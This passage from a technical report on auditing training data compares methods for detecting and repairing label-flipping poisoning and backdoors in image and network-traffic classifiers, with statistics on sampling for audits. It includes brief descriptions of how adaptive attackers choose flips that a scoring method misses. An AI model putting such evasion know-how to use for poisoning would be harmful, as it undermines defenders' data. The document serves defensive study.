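| Neighbours with a different label | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Similarity to neighbours | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Distance from class averages | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Distance from class averages, without outliers | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |

Without clean-up, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time. The two methods with the lowest AUROC produced the safest models. Both methods score an image by how much closer it is to the average of another class than to the average of its labeled class.

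AUROC is misleading here because it measures the whole ranking, while a clean-up uses only the top. Moving an altered label from position 30,000 to position 10,000 improves the AUROC but makes no difference to someone who deletes the 2,728 top-ranked images. Average precision gives more weight to the top of the list and separates the methods much better. It still doesn't match the outcome exactly, but some of the small differences may be due to chance. Results for the last method varied by about 2.5 percentage points between training runs.

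The number of images deleted matters too. SPECTRE, the defence recommended in the FLIP paper, searches the poisoned model's own features. Against the attack on dogs, it deleted 10,000 images and still left an attack success of 51.3%. Against the attack on trucks, it also deleted 10,000 images and reduced attack success to about 1%, while the last method in the table reached 0.2% by deleting 2,981.

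An attacker who knows the scoring method can also choose flips that it will miss. When Dey and Islam simulated this against the method based on class averages, that method found only 1.4% of the flips, while the simple neighbour test found 58.5%. But in a related experiment, switching to a method the attacker had not targeted didn't make the model clearly safer. One clean-up caught 45% of the flips and another caught 28.4%, but attack success rates after the two clean-ups differed by only about two percentage points.

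An auditor should therefore judge a clean-up by testing the retrained model rather than by counting the wrong labels found. The verified reference flows are a suitable test for ordinary label flipping, but they won't reveal a remaining backdoor because they lack the trigger.

### Would label-free features work for network traffic?

Dey and Islam tested one dataset, one type of model and one working trigger. They point out that DINOv2 had already been trained on similar pictures. A nearest-neighbour vote using only its features classifies CIFAR-10 images with 96.3% accuracy. Nobody appears to have repeated their comparison on network flows.

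No public model for network traffic is equally dependable. *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* (2026) cites earlier findings that pretrained traffic models produce weak features, and that some high accuracies came from overlap between training and test data. Its own model, AlignTraffic, improves on the two models it combines. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) found that features learned on one network did not transfer to another. Five labelled flows per class recovered most of the lost performance, reaching 91% of the score achieved with a hundred per class. This supports adapting a general traffic model with a small trusted subset, but the test covered only three classes of ordinary traffic.

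An auditor can also run the neighbour test directly on packet counts, durations and other measured features, which no label has influenced. The auditor should scale these features first so that large byte counts don't dominate the distances. The test will still miss attacks that look like normal traffic, such as slow password guessing that resembles a user mistyping a password.

Dey and Islam found a way to estimate this problem in advance by counting how many images of one class would pass the neighbour test if relabelled as another class. The count was 0 for trucks relabelled as deer, and the clean-up removed that backdoor. It was 265 for dogs relabelled as cats, and about a quarter of the triggered attacks still succeeded after the clean-up. An auditor could do the same count with verified attack flows, although only one of the four class pairs Dey and Islam attacked had a count of zero.

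### Repairing labels in traffic data

Abrishami combined a decision tree with human review, using 100,000 flows from a network of smart-home devices. About 73% of the flows were attacks. The procedure was:

1. Train a decision tree on the suspect labels, with a minimum number of flows in each leaf so that it can't memorise single flows.
2. In each leaf, treat flows with the less common label as suspects.
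3. Train 500 further trees on the remaining flows and let them vote on each suspect.
4. Send the suspects with the closest votes to an expert, add the answers to the training data, and repeat for five rounds.
5. Give every suspect still unreviewed the majority label of its leaf.

In active learning, a human labels the examples a model is least certain about. With 5% of labels flipped at random, an expert reviewed about 1,270 flows, and the number of wrong labels fell from 5,000 to 106, or by about 98%. With 35% flipped, the expert reviewed about 6,800 flows, and the number of wrong labels again fell by about 98%. The method seems to assume that the expert is always right.

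Decision trees cope well with random flips. The training algorithm chooses each split by how much it reduces the mixture of labels, often measured by Gini impurity. If every label has the same chance η of being flipped, the expected benefit of every possible split shrinks by the same factor, (1 − 2η)². With 25% of labels flipped, each split's expected benefit falls to a quarter, but the ranking of the splits doesn't change. An attacker who only relabels attacks as "benign", or who targets one kind of attack, removes this protection. If most flows in a leaf have altered labels, the procedure will treat the correct labels as suspect.

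The lowest rate of altered labels in the thesis was 5%, far above the 0.1% in the running example. At 5%, the procedure also introduced 33 new errors. If it introduced errors at the same rate in a set of a million flows, it would add 330, a third as many as the attacker made. With so few altered labels, the auditor should use the tree to find suspects but not to relabel them automatically.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Just a little human intelligence feedback!*, present LABOR, a method in which people classify groups of flows. A program sorts the flows into as many clusters as there are classes, without using the labels. A person looks at up to 20 flows from each cluster and names the class most of them belong to. A classifier trained on the suspect labels also predicts a class for each flow, and LABOR deletes every flow whose predicted class differs from the one the person gave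 its cluster.

The test of LABOR on CICIDS2017 planted a backdoor by relabelling 21,630 attack flows as benign. These flows had low values in three features related to packet size and timing. The poisoned model let through 85.64% of the attacks with this pattern. After LABOR deleted 37,835 flows and the model was retrained, it let through 6.14%, and its accuracy on clean data fell only from 95.36% to 94.96%.

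At least 16,205 of the deleted flows must have been correctly labelled, since only 21,630 were poisoned. The number of deletions is also hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy rates. The clusters labelled 89.81% of flows correctly and the classifier 95.36%, so the two should have disagreed on at least 5% of flows. For a dataset of 2.8 million flows, that would mean well over 100,000 deletions. Luo and colleagues may have measured the two rates on different subsets.

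LABOR needs little human work, since a person inspects only about 300 flows for 15 clusters. But attacks make up only 1% of the flows in the running example, so they could easily end up as a small part of a benign cluster. If a cluster of 50,000 flows contained 500 attacks, a person looking at 20 of the flows would almost certainly name the cluster benign and miss the altered labels. The auditor would therefore need many smaller clusters. It also seems better to compare the cluster's name with the recorded label than with the classifier's prediction. If the model had not learned a wrong label, its prediction could match the cluster's name, and the auditor would miss the error.

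### Restoring, deleting and retraining

If a protected first record holds the right label, the auditor can restore it. Otherwise, two reviewers should try to determine the correct label, and the auditor should delete the flow only if they can't, because attacks are rare. In the running example, deleting all 1,000 altered flows would leave 9,000 attacks to train on, while correcting them would restore all 10,000. Dey and Islam tested only deletion, as did Luo and colleagues, so their results don't show whether deletion or correction is better for the model.

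The correction has to go into the label store as well as the training file, or the wrong labels will return in the next update. Training a new model from scratch is also safer than continuing from the poisoned one, which may retain the effects of the wrong labels.

Correcting labels can shorten training. *X-WAD* (2026) reports that about 13.8% of the labels in a dataset of web attacks were wrong, and that a large model seemed to have memorised contradictory examples. After the correction, training took 4.5 hours instead of 18.

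But a repair doesn't always improve the model. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) describes flipping between 3,021 and 13,395 suspect labels in a training set of 100,000 apps. The retrained models had an AUROC between 0.789 and 0.794, compared with 0.794 before the labels were flipped. The suspect labels may have been right, or the errors may have had little effect on the model. Reviewing a random sample of the suspect labels would help tell which.

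### Using the scores in the next audit

Suspicion scores can also make the next audit much smaller. Suppose the 10,000 most suspicious of the 991,000 flows labelled "benign" contain 800 of the 1,000 altered labels. Then 8% of the labels in that group are altered, so an auditor who checks 36 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one altered label. Without the scores, the auditor would need to check about 2,970 flows for the same chance.

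The mismatch rate among suspicious flows says little about the rest, however. An auditor who applied the 8% to all the flows labelled "benign" would estimate about 79,000 altered labels. Counting the flagged flows is no better. Li and colleagues give the exact relation:

share flagged = true share of wrong labels × recall / precision

Recall is the share of wrong labels that the method flags, and precision is the share of flagged labels that are actually wrong. If a method flagged 5,000 of the million flows, including 800 of the 1,000 altered ones, recall would be 80% and precision 16%. The flagged share would be 0.5%, five times the true poisoning rate. If a method misses most wrong labels but rarely flags a correct one, its flagged share underestimates the poisoning rate.

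To estimate the poisoning rate, the auditor has to sample the less suspicious flows at random too, and weight each group by its size. With 3,000 checks, the auditor could draw 500 from the 10,000 most suspicious flows and 2,500 from the other 981,000. Each mismatch in the suspicious group then stands for 20 flows, so 40 mismatches give an estimate of 800 altered labels. If the other 2,500 checks find nothing, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1,175 of the 981,000 less suspicious flows have wrong labels.

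The random part is also the only protection against an attacker who knows how the scores work and relabels only flows that receive ordinary scores.

After a successful repair, the remaining errors are harder to find. If the clean-up corrected 900 of the 1,000 altered labels, the auditor would need to check about 29,500 labels drawn at random from the whole set for a 95% chance of finding one of the other 100. If those 100 all came from the suspect supplier, 2,950 random checks of that supplier's flows would be enough. With a complete independent list of the 10,000 real attacks, the auditor would need to check only 294 of them.
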